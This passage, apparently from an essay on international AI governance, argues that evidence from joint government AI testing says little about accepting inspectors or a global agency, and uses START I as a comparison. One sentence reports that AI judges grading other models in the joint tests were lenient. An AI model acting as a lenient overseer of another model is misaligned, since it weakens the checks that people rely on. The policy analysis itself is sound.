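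The same mistake occurs in arguments about feasibility. Governments already test AI models together, but this is weak evidence that they would accept inspectors. Britain reveals very little when it compares test scores with Japan, while an inspector in a data centre could see what governments and companies most want to hide.

Evidence about one kind of proposal is relevant to another when both share the feature the evidence is about. The AI judges in the joint tests were lenient, and if a treaty inspector or the staff of a global laboratory plan to let one AI model grade another, this should worry them as much as it worries the testing network. START I is good evidence that two rivals can let each other's inspectors into guarded sites, but it is not evidence about a global agency that could close those sites.
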